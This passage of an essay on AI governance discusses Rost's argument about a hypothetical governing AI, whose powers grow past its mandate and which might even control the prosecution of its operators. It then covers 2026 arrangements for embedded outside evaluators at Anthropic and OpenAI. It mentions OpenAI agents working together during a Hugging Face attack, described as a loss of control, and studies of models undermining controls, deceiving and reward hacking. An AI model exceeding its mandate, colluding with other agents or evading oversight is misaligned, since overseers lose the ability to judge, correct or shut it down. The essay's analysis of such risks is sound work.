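On subsidiarity, Rost expects the AI's powers to grow even if it never breaks a rule. Legislatures that saw it succeed would give it more work, and in an emergency people would probably accept it exceeding its mandate. He thinks independent review of whether the AI had exceeded its mandate might prevent this growth.

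He suggests making the system resilient by having several AIs check one another. This may be harder than he implies, because competing companies' models already share some biases, and OpenAI's agents began working together within hours during the attack on Hugging Face.

Rost finds that several safeguards on a governing AI would fail together if its overseers could not judge its performance for themselves. Legislators can question a central bank's governor and choose a successor even if the bank reveals little about its reasoning. One of these checks can work when another is weak, but they all require overseers who can tell how well the bank is performing. Without that ability, an AI's overseers would not know whether to believe its explanations, when to challenge it or whether to replace it.

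Rost argues that the criteria do not make the AI's failure inevitable, although they come largely from democratic theory and he defines the AI as far more capable than any person. He says the same criteria give mixed results for existing bodies, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that the criteria do not rule out every unelected authority. But the result for the AI still depends heavily on his assumption that people could not follow its reasoning. He accepts that if the reasoning were merely hidden, and researchers could learn to read it, the AI's lack of legitimacy might be a technical problem.

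People can see that their neighbours are starving without following a ruler's reasoning. Rost suggests restricting a governing AI to fields where people can assess its results. Famine relief would meet that condition better than most fields, provided the AI did not also produce the death statistics.

### Outside checks on AI developers

No government is yet trying to control a governing AI, but AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

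Evaluators used to get access to many models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In October Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company equipment and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs permission to publish. AI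 companies choose their own evaluators, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust the results.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced pilots by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly what limits it placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking.

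Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction, because employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access falls short of the pledge.

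These arrangements mostly serve the information effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A developer that ignores the findings can still lose customers or be taken to court. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

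California can bring that case because OpenAI does not run the state's government or its courts. The evaluators are checking a company that still has to obey the law. A governing AI with the final say over public decisions might also decide whether to prosecute its operators. Evaluators who found a fault would then need courts that the AI did not control, and people who could in practice switch it off.
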